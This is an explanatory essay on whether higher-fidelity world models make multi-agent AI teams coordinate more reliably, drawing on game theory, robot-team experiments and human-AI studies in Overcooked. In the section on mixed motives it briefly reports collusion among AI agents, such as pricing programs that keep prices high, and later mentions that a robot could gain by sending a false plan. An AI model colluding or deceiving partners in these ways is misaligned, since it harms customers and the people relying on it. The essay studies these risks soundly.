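# Do better world models make multi-agent AI systems coordinate more reliably?

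## The argument and what it has to show

An AI agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions to pursue a goal. A multi-agent AI system is a group of these agents acting in the same environment. They may be warehouse robots, players in a video game, or copies of a large language model (LLM, a program trained on text that can also plan and use software tools) sharing a programming job. What one agent does changes what the others should do. Coordination means fitting their actions together by dividing the work, timing it, and avoiding duplicated or conflicting effort.

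One natural way to improve coordination is to give each agent a better picture of its surroundings. Engineers call that picture a world model, though they use the term loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to learned simulators, video generators and several other kinds of program. The narrower sense that matters for coordination is an agent's internal means of predicting the next state from the present state and the actions taken. Other agents are part of the world, so a complete world model would cover them too. The part that predicts another agent's or person's beliefs, goals or next actions is a partner model. Fidelity is how closely a model's predictions match what happens.

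The question is whether higher-fidelity world models make coordination more reliable, and reliability requires more than good average performance. A team is reliable if it succeeds consistently across repeated runs, with partners it has not met before, and in situations where a mistake would have serious consequences.

### The case for better models

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda, lists four capabilities that cooperation draws on: understanding, communication, commitment (binding oneself to a course of action) and institutions (shared rules and conventions). It starts with understanding, which it illustrates with two researchers, here called Row and Column, who must each pick a problem to work on. Column prefers problem C. Row is happy with either problem as long as they work together. In each cell below, the first number is Row's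 payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column works on C | Column works on D |
|---|---|---|
| Row works on C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Row works on D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column does better with C whatever Row does. Suppose Row doesn't know this and thinks Column will choose C with probability *q*. Row then expects 1.1*q* − 0.1 from working on C and 1 − *q* from working on D, so C is better only when *q* is above 11/21, or about 0.52. At *q* = 0.5, Row picks D and Column picks C, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5, when each could have had 1. Raising Row's estimate from 50% to 53% would lead Row to pick C, and both would get 1. The argument is most persuasive in a case like this, where a small improvement in Row's model of its partner is enough to make coordination succeed.

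Dafoe and colleagues also have a more general version. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Each agent's choice is then a best reply to the others' choices, which means that it fits a correct prediction of them. So, they argue, agents that understood each other's strategies well enough would need nothing more to find and keep up any cooperative arrangement open to them. (They add that agents will rarely get that far by watching behaviour, because strategies are unobservable and the space of possible ones is enormous.)

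The same idea appears in practical risk work. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists deficient theory of mind as one of six ways an organisation's own team of LLM agents can fail. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want or intend. The paper gives the invented example of a retailer with three agents. One forecasts a 300% surge in demand for retro games consoles. The inventory agent reads the forecast and places huge orders, assuming prices will stay the same. The pricing agent reads the same forecast and raises prices by 250%, so demand collapses just as the shipments arrive.

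A better partner model may solve the problem, but the agents can still fail to coordinate if both correctly predict each other's original plan and adjust at the same time. The inventory agent expects high prices, so it orders very little. The pricing agent expects full warehouses, so it keeps prices low. The retailer then has too little stock to meet demand. Neither prediction matched what the other agent did, because both agents had changed their plans.

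### Five steps

So the route from better models to better coordination is longer than it looks. It has five steps:

1. The model becomes more accurate.
2. It is accurate about what the decision depends on.
3. The agent acts on it.
4. The agents' choices fit each other.
5. The agents want the joint outcome. ("Want" is shorthand for whatever objective an agent's design or training makes it pursue.)

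A model can become more accurate without becoming more useful. Zhu notes that a model needs to reproduce only the properties of reality that matter for its purpose. A warehouse robot might halve its average prediction error by learning the floor in finer detail and still be unable to predict whether the robot ahead is about to turn left.

An agent with an accurate model of its partner may still fail to act on it. In *Position*, a critique of theory-of-mind tests for LLMs, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting a partner's behaviour, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting sensibly to that behaviour. Many of the open-source models they tested were strong at the first but struggled with the second, even when the partner followed a very simple rule. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this problem a knowing-doing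 gap, because what a model predicts in words doesn't consistently match what it then does. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in those experiments, so the results are better evidence that the gap exists than of how wide it is today. The gap is easy to miss in the original argument because Dafoe and colleagues define understanding as adequately taking predictions into account, which already assumes that the agent uses them.

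### Two robots at a doorway

The fourth step can fail even when the first three hold. Suppose two robots approach a doorway from opposite sides, and only one can fit through at a time. Each has a perfect model of the room, including the map, the other robot's position and speed, and what will happen if both enter at once. They serve the same owner, who only cares that both get through. Each must choose whether to go or wait at the same moment as the other, without exchanging messages.

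| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| A waits | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

When A goes and B waits, neither gains by switching alone. If A waited too, both would stand still and get 0, and if B went too, they would collide and get 0. This is therefore an equilibrium, and so is A waiting and B going, for the same reason. The two equilibria are equally good, and the perfect model of the room contains nothing that favours one over the other.

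If each robot flips a fair coin to decide whether to go or wait, both go with probability 1/4 and both wait with probability 1/4, so they fail half the time. A biased coin makes failure more likely, because if each robot goes with probability *p*, exactly one goes with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 1/2 when *p* = 1/2. If the robots run identical software with no randomness from positions that mirror each other, both make the same choice and they fail every time.

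Retrying helps as long as failure does little harm. If the robots can flip again, they need two rounds on average, and ten failures in a row would happen about once in a thousand tries. But if a collision breaks them, each round ends in success with probability 1/2, a crash with probability 1/4 and a harmless standstill with probability 1/4. If they retry after every standstill, one meeting in three ends in a crash.

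A better partner model wouldn't settle which robot goes first. If A predicts that B will wait, A goes, and if B predicts that A will go, B waits, so both predictions come true. The same is true if the robots swap roles. Since the predictions are perfectly accurate in both cases, accuracy can't determine which case occurs. That takes a convention, such as letting the robot leaving the room go first. A convention is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it works because everyone follows it.

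There is a fair objection here, which is that a convention is itself a fact about one's partners, and a good enough partner model would include it. That is true where a convention already exists and the agent has had a chance to learn it. It gives no help to two robots from different manufacturers meeting for the first time, because there is no shared habit yet for a model to be accurate about. Dafoe and colleagues make a related distinction between sustaining a cooperative equilibrium, for which experience is a guide, and moving to a new one, for which it isn't. (Even an established rule works only if each robot can count on the other to count on it, which leads to what game theorists call common knowledge.)

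Agents that learn conflicting conventions can coordinate worse than agents that learn none. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian practice of pulling over to the left, then put both on the same simulated road. Untrained copies failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 scenarios, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). The model is old, the sample is small, and GPT-4 wrote the training examples, so the exact failure rate is a poor guide to other settings. The direction of the effect is still instructive, because each copy had learned more about how one country drives and the pair coordinated far worse as a result.

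### Measuring reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to split reliability into four parts: consistency (the same result on repeated runs), robustness (steady performance when conditions change), predictability (confidence that matches the agent's success) and safety (limited harm from failures). They score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The coin-flipping robots, at *p* = 0.5, score 0, and a pair that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. The identical robots that always fail score 1, the maximum, so consistency has to be read alongside the success rate.

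Average success rates also don't show how severe the failures are. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents are benign and a few are catastrophic, so two teams with the same success rate can carry very different risks. Testing a team also requires varying the partners. Many agents learn through self-play (training with copies of themselves), and a high score with a copy may reflect a convention that unfamiliar partners don't share.

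### Common interest and mixed motives

The doorway is a game of common interest because the two payoffs in every cell are equal, so each outcome is as good for A as it is for B. Common interest requires agents to rank the outcomes identically, as teammates do when they win a prize together or not at all. Symmetrical preferences aren't enough, as Hammond and colleagues point out, because two agents can both want a prize that only one of them can win, in which case their interests conflict.

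In most situations interests overlap only in part, and these are the mixed-motive ones. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, given here with the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| A defects | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If B cooperates, A gets 1.5 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 0 by defecting and −0.5 by cooperating. Defecting is half a point better in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both defect and get 0 when they could each have had 1 by cooperating. Even a perfect model of its partner wouldn't change either agent's choice, because defecting is best whatever the model predicts.

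Extra insight can even undermine cooperation. If the two play exactly ten rounds, both defect in the last because there is no later cooperation to protect. If each knows the other will reason this way, cooperating in round nine brings no later benefit, so both defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Dafoe and colleagues explain that for both to defect from round one, each player must know the length of the game, know that the other knows it, and so on for about as many layers as there are rounds. Players who reason through fewer layers can keep cooperating for a while.

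Many cases lie in between. If the doorway robots belong to rival couriers, each courier wants its own robot to go first, but both badly want to avoid a crash. An "I'm going" message is then a bargaining move rather than plain information, and the other robot may do well to ignore it.

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to act together. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have left at least one better off and none worse off. Collusion is cooperation that people outside the group don't want, such as pricing programs that keep prices high at customers' expense. Colluding agents succeed by their own standards, so better coordination is not always desirable. Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that miscoordination will tend to ease as AI systems become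 more capable, while conflict and collusion may get worse. On that forecast, the general argument is most plausible when agents share a goal.

### Three measures of a better model

Researchers who report that a better model helped, or didn't, may be measuring different things. The most direct measure is a learned model's prediction error, which is found by comparing its forecast of the next state with what happened. The second measure applies the same test to predictions about other agents. Reid and colleagues suggest making each agent in a simulation write down what it expects the others to do before it acts, and scoring those forecasts over many runs. The third measure is general capability, where the experimenter swaps in a stronger LLM and assumes that it also has a more accurate model of the world.

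There is a serious argument for that assumption. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue goals made of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best possible agent. They prove that anyone who can observe how such an agent acts on different goals can work out a model of its environment. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

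$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound falls from about 0.11 at *n* = 51 to about 0.05 at *n* = 201. Agents that handle longer tasks must therefore have more accurate information about their world, whether or not anyone designed them to.

But the guarantee is weak for rare events. With *P* = 0.01 and *n* = 51, the permitted error is 0.021, about twice the probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. Rare events often make a coordination failure serious. The proof also assumes a single agent in an environment that it observes fully and whose rules stay fixed. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of their world and to agents that act partly at random, though the model recovered from a partly random agent is less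 accurate. A partner with settled habits could perhaps count as part of a fixed environment, but not one that is still learning. Richens and colleagues also state that they prove only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

General capability is therefore only a proxy for fidelity, and a poor guide to reliability. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. A stronger LLM may also follow instructions more closely, write clearer messages and make fewer mistakes of its own. If a team coordinates better after switching to one, a more accurate model of the partner is just one possible reason.

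## Teams of robots and game agents with learned world models

The argument is most likely to hold for teams that share a single reward and train together. Their agents all have the same goal, so the fifth step holds by design, and they have had thousands of practice runs to adapt to each other. Researchers can also remove or damage the world model and measure how much worse the team does, which makes it easier to tell whether the model was responsible for any success.

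### How a robot plans with a learned model

Most of these systems use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and changes its behaviour to get more of it. A model-free agent learns only from the results of its actions, while a model-based agent also learns to predict those results, so it can try out actions in its predictions before taking them.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models*, built a model-based system for robot teams called SeqWM. At each moment, every robot goes through the same steps:

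1. It compresses its sensor readings into a short list of numbers, known as a latent state.
2. It draws up 536 candidate plans, each three actions long. It generates 512 of them by random variation, and a trained network suggests the other 24.
3. It runs each plan through its world model. The model takes the latent state, the first planned action and a message about teammates' plans, and predicts the next latent state and the reward. It repeats this from the predicted state until it has an imagined trajectory of three steps.
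4. It scores the trajectories, keeps the best 64 and shifts its plan towards them.
5. After six rounds of this search, it shares its plan, takes the first action and starts again with fresh sensor readings.

The score of a trajectory is

$$V = \hat r_0 + \gamma \hat r_1 + \gamma^2 \hat r_2 + \gamma^3 Q$$

where the *r̂* terms are the predicted rewards, γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and *Q* is an estimate of everything the team will earn after the third step. To train the model, the system compares each predicted state and reward with what followed and adjusts the model to shrink the difference. The whole search takes about 13 milliseconds on one graphics processor, which is fast enough for most robots.

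Other systems train on imagined trajectories. The Dreamer family of programs, the starting point for *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025), trains its policy (the rule that turns situations into actions) entirely inside the learned model. When agents see only part of the scene, such a model also needs a memory. According to the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a common design keeps a running summary of past observations and actions, and a second variable for whatever the agent can't observe.

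### One model or several

With several robots, the next state depends on all of their actions. If each robot has five possible actions, a team of four has 5⁴ = 625 joint actions and a team of ten has almost ten million.

A centralised world model takes in all the agents' observations and actions together. It can learn how one robot's push changes what another can lift, but it has to cover an enormous number of combinations of observations and actions, and it needs every agent's data in one place.

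In a decentralised design, each agent has its own model and treats its teammates as part of the surroundings. If *s* is the present state, *a* is A's action and *b* is B's, then A's model has to learn

$$P_A(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b P(s' \mid s,a,b)\,\pi_B(b \mid s)$$

where π_B is how likely B is to choose each action. So A's forecast is an average over everything B might do. If B pushes a box to the left half the time and to the right half the time, the average outcome is a box that stays put, which never happens.

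SeqWM uses a sequential design, which lies between the two. Robot 1 plans first and sends its planned actions and predicted states to robot 2, which plans around them and passes both sets on to robot 3. Each model stays small because it only has to choose one robot's actions. The order also solves the doorway problem. If the first robot plans to go through, waiting will score best in the second robot's search, so the planning order serves as a convention. But robot 1 has to plan without knowing what the others will do, and SeqWM can't change the order during a task to put the robot with the hardest job first. Each robot also reads its predecessor's latest stored plan instead of waiting for it to finish planning, so that plan may be slightly out of date.

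Zhao and colleagues compared the accuracy of the three designs on a simulated task in which two robot hands open a bottle. They recorded 50,000 steps of random movement, trained one model of each design on that data, all the same size, and measured their errors on 1,000 new steps. The sequential and centralised models had similarly low errors, and the decentralised model was much less accurate. This is good evidence for the first step of the argument, although random movement rarely produces the moments that matter most, such as both hands gripping the bottle at once.

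### SeqWM in simulation and on real robots

Zhao and colleagues used two sets of simulated tasks to test whether the accuracy was useful. In Bi-DexHands, two agents each control one hand and have to throw and catch an object, pull the cap off a pen or open a pair of scissors. In Multi-Quad, four-legged robots push a large box to a target, pass through a narrow gate without colliding, or herd another robot into a pen. They compared their system with three model-free methods and another that learns a world model.

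SeqWM learned faster and reached higher final rewards on the hand tasks. On several of them, it came close to the best possible performance within two to four million steps. In the gate and herding tasks, its success rate approached 100% early in training.

A world model that halves the practice a team needs saves time and wear on its robots, but it doesn't make coordination more reliable if a slower team ends up with the same success rate. The higher final rewards on the hand tasks are therefore more relevant than the learning speed. On the two hardest hand tasks, SeqWM's results also varied less between training runs. For the gate and herding tasks, Zhao and colleagues emphasise faster learning.

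A further test compared the full SeqWM system with two versions that had parts removed. One kept the world models but stopped robots from sharing plans. The other had no world model but let robots exchange single-step messages. The full system did best, followed by the version with only world models, then the version with only messages. So prediction helped even when the robots couldn't communicate, and sharing predictions helped further. But the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of model accuracy, because a robot without a model also can't search through 536 plans.

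The physical tests used two wheeled, four-legged robots in a room of 8 by 5 metres. At a gate one metre wide, too narrow for both, one robot slowed down to let the other go first, and the first robot through then moved aside to make room. In the box task, one robot supplied most of the force while the other steered. These behaviours match those in the simulation, but Zhao and colleagues describe individual runs and give no success rate. An eight-camera motion-capture system also supplied the position of every robot and object, so the robots had much better information about their surroundings than they would have in a warehouse.

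### Sending a plan instead of a signal

SeqWM's messages contain plans. Hill and colleagues tested whether sending plans is better than letting agents invent their own signals. They put two agents on a grid with two goals, and the team succeeded when each agent stood on a different goal. Each agent could see only two cells away and had 200 steps. The team earned 1 point for success, lost 0.1 if both agents stood on the same goal, and lost 0.01 for every step.

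In one condition, each agent sent a single bit (0 or 1) per step, and the shared reward was the only guide to what the bit should mean. In the other, each agent imagined its next three steps using its own policy and a small transition network. A second network then compressed the imagined trajectory into a message of eight symbols, each with eight possible values. The share of successful episodes was:

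| Grid | No messages | One-bit signal | Imagined plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15 × 15 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

Hill and colleagues credit the world model for the huge gap, but their experiment changed several things at once. The plan-sending agents' messages had eight symbols with eight possible values each, or 24 bits, while the self-taught signal had one bit. Message size can't fully explain the gap, because training usually failed to reach even a 1% success rate when they gave the self-taught signal more symbols or more values. But the plan-sending agents also had an extra network for composing messages, and the experiment had no condition that kept this network and removed the imagined plan.

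A more basic problem with using the result as evidence about fidelity is that Hill and colleagues never trained the transition network to predict the next state, or measured how well it did so. The network learned only from the team's reward, so the "imagined trajectory" might be an accurate forecast or an internal calculation that happens to produce useful messages.

The 0% success rate for agents without messages is also odd. On a 10 × 10 grid, two randomly moving agents have about a 2 in 10,000 chance of standing on different goals at any given step, so they would succeed in roughly 3% of 200-step episodes. A trained team that never succeeds has probably learned to do worse than random movement. The 0% therefore looks more like a failure of training than proof that the task is impossible without communication.

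### Changing only the prediction

*MAWAM* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment with simulated teams of two to four robot arms, keeping the network the same and changing only whether it learns to predict. The system generates every arm's next 24 actions together with the camera images those actions should produce, about 1.2 seconds ahead. The arms carry out the first eight actions, then the system takes new images and replans. One network computes all the actions at once, so coordination doesn't require each arm to predict what the others will do.

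In one variant, they stopped training the network to predict the team's future images and left everything else alone. In another, they kept that training but blocked the exchange of information between arms. These are the success rates over 100 trials per task:

| Task | Full system | No training on the team's future images | No exchange between arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a barrier together | 100% | 99% | 99% |
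| Hold a lid open while another arm puts food in | 78% | 47% | 54% |
| Align a camera with an object | 100% | 94% | 99% |
| Pass a shoe along four arms | 95% | 91% | 39% |

Learning to predict made a large difference in the lid task, where the arms have to keep objects in the right positions relative to each other, but little difference in the relay, which depended far more on each arm having access to the others' intended actions. Even within one system, the benefit of a better world model varied with what the task required.

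Learning to predict had improved the network, but surprisingly, the robot arms didn't need a finished prediction to act. When Fan and colleagues left the future images as random noise at run time, so that the network never completed a forecast, success rates stayed about the same in all eight tasks. The largest fall, from 78% to 70%, could easily be chance. The third step of the argument, in which the agent acts on its model, can apparently happen during training instead of at the moment of decision.

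Role labels affected success even more than prediction did. The full system gives each arm a role, such as lid holder or food handler. When every arm had the same role label, success fell from 78% to 0% in the lid task and from 100% to 8% in the camera task. In the camera task, the arms lifted the camera in 74 of 100 trials but the object in only 8. These arms had learned to predict the team's future and could exchange information, but they had no reliable way to decide which arm should do which job.

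Fan and colleagues also tested how an arm in the relay responds to a delay by holding the other arm still for 16 steps just after it released the shoe. The receiving arm typically started 12 steps later than usual when the arms exchanged information, and 6 steps later when they didn't. The team with the exchange succeeded in 99% of delayed trials and 95% of trials with no delay, while the team without it succeeded in 44% and 39%. The delay lowered neither team's success rate, so the test shows a difference in timing but doesn't explain the difference in success.

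On three tasks with two real robots, the full system succeeded in 67.8% of trials and the version without exchange in 52.2%. Each version had 90 trials in total, so a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. Exchange clearly improved coordination, but the full system still wasn't reliable, since it failed in about a third of trials.

All these variants turn prediction on or off, so they don't test whether making it more accurate improves coordination. The closest test of accuracy involves a single agent. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026), a small language model learned to predict the results of its actions while it practised household and shopping tasks set in text. When the researchers shuffled the training data so that results no longer matched the actions that caused them, most of the benefit disappeared, so practice at prediction wasn't enough without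 the correct results. A similar experiment on a team, measuring coordination at several levels of prediction accuracy, would be much more informative than another comparison between complete systems.

### Small errors add up

A model that predicts one step well can still predict fifty steps badly, because it builds each prediction on the last. Suppose that it gets each step right with probability 0.99, and that one mistake spoils the rest of the forecast. The chance of a correct forecast after 50 steps is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If three agents each need a correct prediction at every step and their mistakes are independent, the chance is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%. (If all three always made their mistakes at the same moments, it would stay at 61%.)

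Real errors are usually less clear-cut, since a prediction can be a few centimetres off and still be useful, but they do grow as the model predicts further ahead. Fan and colleagues checked whether each predicted image of a moving scene matched the real scene at the right moment. When two arms passed a shoe, the timing was right for 83% of predictions 0.3 seconds ahead and 69% of predictions 1.2 seconds ahead.

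Designers cope by planning only a short way ahead and replanning often. SeqWM predicts three steps, and in the example above three agents would get all of those right with probability 0.99⁹, or about 91%. Short plans work well when the robots can correct a mistake as soon as they see it, but they help less when an early choice commits the team. If two robots carry a table into a corridor that is too narrow at the far end, accurate predictions of the next three steps won't reveal the problem. SeqWM then depends on *Q*, its estimate of the rewards beyond the third step, and a good dynamics model doesn't guarantee that *Q* is right.

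### Accurate in the wrong places

Suppose a gate leaves a robot 5 cm to spare on each side. Model A is off by 1 cm across 95% of the room and by 10 cm in the remaining 5%, near the gate, so its average error is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 cm. Model B is off by 3 cm everywhere. Model A's average error is less than half of Model B's, but a robot using Model A hits the gatepost, while one using Model B gets through.

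Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers train the model to predict well but judge it by how well the robot performs, and better predictions don't always improve performance. In their experiments, more accurate one-step predictions didn't always come with better control. They proposed weighting the training examples so that the model is most accurate where the task needs it.

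Searching for the best plan can make the mismatch worse. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, point out that an agent may seek out the few situations where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. A planner selects plans with high predicted scores, and some scores are high only because of an error. If SeqWM's 536 candidates were all equally good and their scores contained independent random errors, the top score would be too high by about three standard deviations of that error on average. Averaging over the best 64 plans reduces this error but doesn't remove it. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest training the model and the policy towards a single goal, so that the model improves only in ways that help the agent act.

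In a team, what a world model predicts can matter as much as its accuracy. In *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025), a model that forecast only the team's total reward produced no useful behaviour in a cooperative cooking game. Training succeeded when the model instead forecast the reward from each kind of event separately. SeqWM partly addresses this problem by training its latent states to predict rewards and long-term value as well as the next state, which makes them more likely to keep the details that affect the score.

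### Partners that keep learning

A model can also become wrong while the physical world stays the same, because another robot changes its behavior. Suppose robot A learned its model while robot B was giving way at the gate 90% of the time, so the model predicts that going first will work 90% of the time. If B then continues training and starts giving way only 20% of the time, A's model still predicts 90%.

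In the formula for the decentralised model, π_B has changed but the physics hasn't. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. A centralised model that takes B's action as an input would still correctly predict what happens if both robots go. But A would still need to know whether B will go, and a prediction based on its old experience would now be wrong. If both robots are learning, each one's improvement can make the other's model outdated.

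It can also be hard to tell what has changed. *MetaMind* (2026), a proposal for world models that infer other agents' goals and beliefs, points out that several explanations can fit the same observation. If B stops in front of the gate, it may be giving way, have a new destination, or have broken down. Each explanation leads to a different prediction about what B will do next.

*Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training mainly on recent experience lets a world model keep up with teammates as their behaviour changes. However, a model trained this way has fewer examples of rare events to learn from. SeqWM instead updates its robots one after another during training, so that each learns from the newest predictions of the robots updated before it. Both methods help a team that learns together, but neither gives a robot experience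 with partners from outside that team.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues doesn't fill that gap, because it covers a single agent in an environment with fixed rules. An extension, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, also assumes fixed rules, so neither result guarantees anything about partners that are learning. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that aims only at the next step needs no world model, so good coordination over a very short exchange isn't evidence that a robot has one.

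The experiments with robots and grids don't cover unfamiliar partners either. Hill and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Fan and colleagues all tested teams whose members had trained together using a shared reward or set of demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues say that SeqWM's value is unexplored in competitive or mixed-motive settings, where a robot might gain by sending a false plan. Fan and colleagues leave human partners and changes in team membership during a task to future work. The successes are therefore evidence about familiar teammates with a common goal, and none of the experiments tested what happens when a robot from another manufacturer joins the team.

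## Working with people: Overcooked and Diplomacy

People are the most important unfamiliar partners. Developers can't put a person through millions of practice games, so an agent that will work with people needs a substitute to train with, and an obvious one is a program that imitates people. If accuracy makes a good training partner, a closer imitation should produce an agent that works better with real people.

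Researchers have tested this idea in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share one score, and in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players need allies but only one can win.

### Two cooks, one score

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points. The five kitchens pose different problems:

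| Kitchen | What makes it hard |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily get in each other's way |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for a different part of the work |
| Coordination Ring | Both cooks must go clockwise or both anticlockwise, or they block each other |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter is quicker than carrying them around it |

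Self-play had already produced very strong programs for competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues argue that assuming the other player is perfect is safer in competitive games than in cooperative ones. Suppose a program in a competitive game makes this assumption and picks a move that guarantees it 3 points. If the opponent blunders, the program might get 7. In a cooperative game, the same program picks a move that earns the team 8 points if its partner replies perfectly, but if the partner blunders, the team might get 1.

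To build their imitation of people, Carroll and colleagues recorded 12 to 17 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They trained a network on these recordings to predict what a person would do next in a given situation, a method known as behavioural cloning. They made two imitations, one from each half of the recordings, and used one as a training partner and the other as a stand-in for people in tests.

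Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the stand-in. Agents trained with the imitation did better with the stand-in. A third group trained with the stand-in itself, which gave them an exact model of the test partner, and did better still. The last two groups differed mainly in how accurate their training partner was, so this is direct evidence that a more accurate model helped.

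The researchers then paired each of 60 people with one type of agent. The imitation-trained agent scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in two. Its overall lead over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but only after Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games in which people did nothing, left early or mostly tried to provoke the agent. With those games included, the lead was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

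The self-play agents often failed because they kept to conventions their human partners didn't share. In Asymmetric Advantages, they only used the top pot, so they stood waiting for soup there while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they usually kept to one direction and repeatedly collided with the person until the person gave way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that self-play did less badly with real people than with the stand-in because people could learn these habits. If so, some of the coordination came from the person's model of the agent.

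In another experiment, Carroll and colleagues wrote a planner that searched for the best actions given a prediction of its partner's behaviour. With the exact model of the stand-in, it did well. With the other imitation, which came from the same kind of data, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. Nothing broke the loop because the planner and its partner both always chose the action they rated highest. A small loss of accuracy therefore caused complete failure in some games, which matters more for reliability than a slightly lower average would.

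### Training with many partners and no human data

There is another explanation for the success of imitation. An imitation of people behaves more erratically than an expert agent, so its training partner meets a wider range of situations. The agent may have learned to cope with variety and very little about people. Carroll and colleagues considered this and thought it unlikely, partly because agents that had trained in a small group did no better with people than agents that had trained alone. (The group had only three members, which is not much variety.)

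Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, went much further with variety. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play from different random starting points, so that they can arrive at different conventions. Save each agent when it is untrained, when it earns about half its final reward, and when it is fully trained. This gives 96 partners with a wide range of skill.
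2. Freeze all 96 and train a new agent to work with partners drawn at random from the pool. The partners can't change, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

In one test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games. Teams with this agent delivered more soups than teams with an imitation-trained agent, a self-play agent or an agent trained in an ordinary group (p < 0.001 in each case). People also preferred it as a partner, though only narrowly over the imitation-trained agent (p = 0.047). The imitation-trained agent beat the self-play agent, which supports the earlier finding.

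So an agent doesn't need a faithful imitation of people to work well with them. Strouse and colleagues also varied the training pool and counted deliveries with a stand-in for people, which gives a better idea of what it does need:

| Training pool | Soups delivered per game |
|---|---|
| 32 agents, fully trained only | 4.7 |
| 32 agents, fully trained only, with varied network designs | 7.0 |
| 4 agents at three skill levels | 8.4 |
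| 32 agents at three skill levels | 10.6 |
| 128 agents at three skill levels | 10.8 |

Training with twelve partners of mixed ability (four agents, each at three levels) worked much better than training with 32 experts. This makes sense if people are hard to work with mainly because they hesitate, wander and make mistakes. Carroll and colleagues had similarly found that a planner that assumed a perfect partner lost many points because people moved more slowly than it predicted. Half-trained agents may resemble people more than experts do, even though they aren't designed to.

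The new agent also behaved more like people in one respect. In kitchens with two pots, people and the new agent each used both pots about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one. The new agent may therefore have had a better model of human partners without any human data, but Strouse and colleagues measured only the agents' behaviour and did not test how well they could predict people.

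The comparison with imitation isn't quite fair either. The imitation-trained agent trained with one imitated partner, based on half of five recorded games per kitchen, while its rival trained with 96 partners. This shows that a varied pool beats a single imitation based on little data, but a varied pool of good imitations might do better than both, and Strouse and colleagues suggest trying it. Carroll and colleagues had suggested much the same, adding that the individual models needn't be accurate as long as together they cover the range of human behaviour, so fidelity would still matter for the set as a whole.

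*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) compared four agents in games with 25 people in Coordination Ring. Only CoMeDi, which had trained on a set of deliberately different conventions, beat the average score of people playing with an expert human (p = 0.045). Of 5,000 situations CoMeDi met while playing with people, 2,349 matched one particular convention with a probability above 50%. The other 2,651 (53%) had no match that clear, so CoMeDi's success probably didn't depend on having practised exactly what people do.

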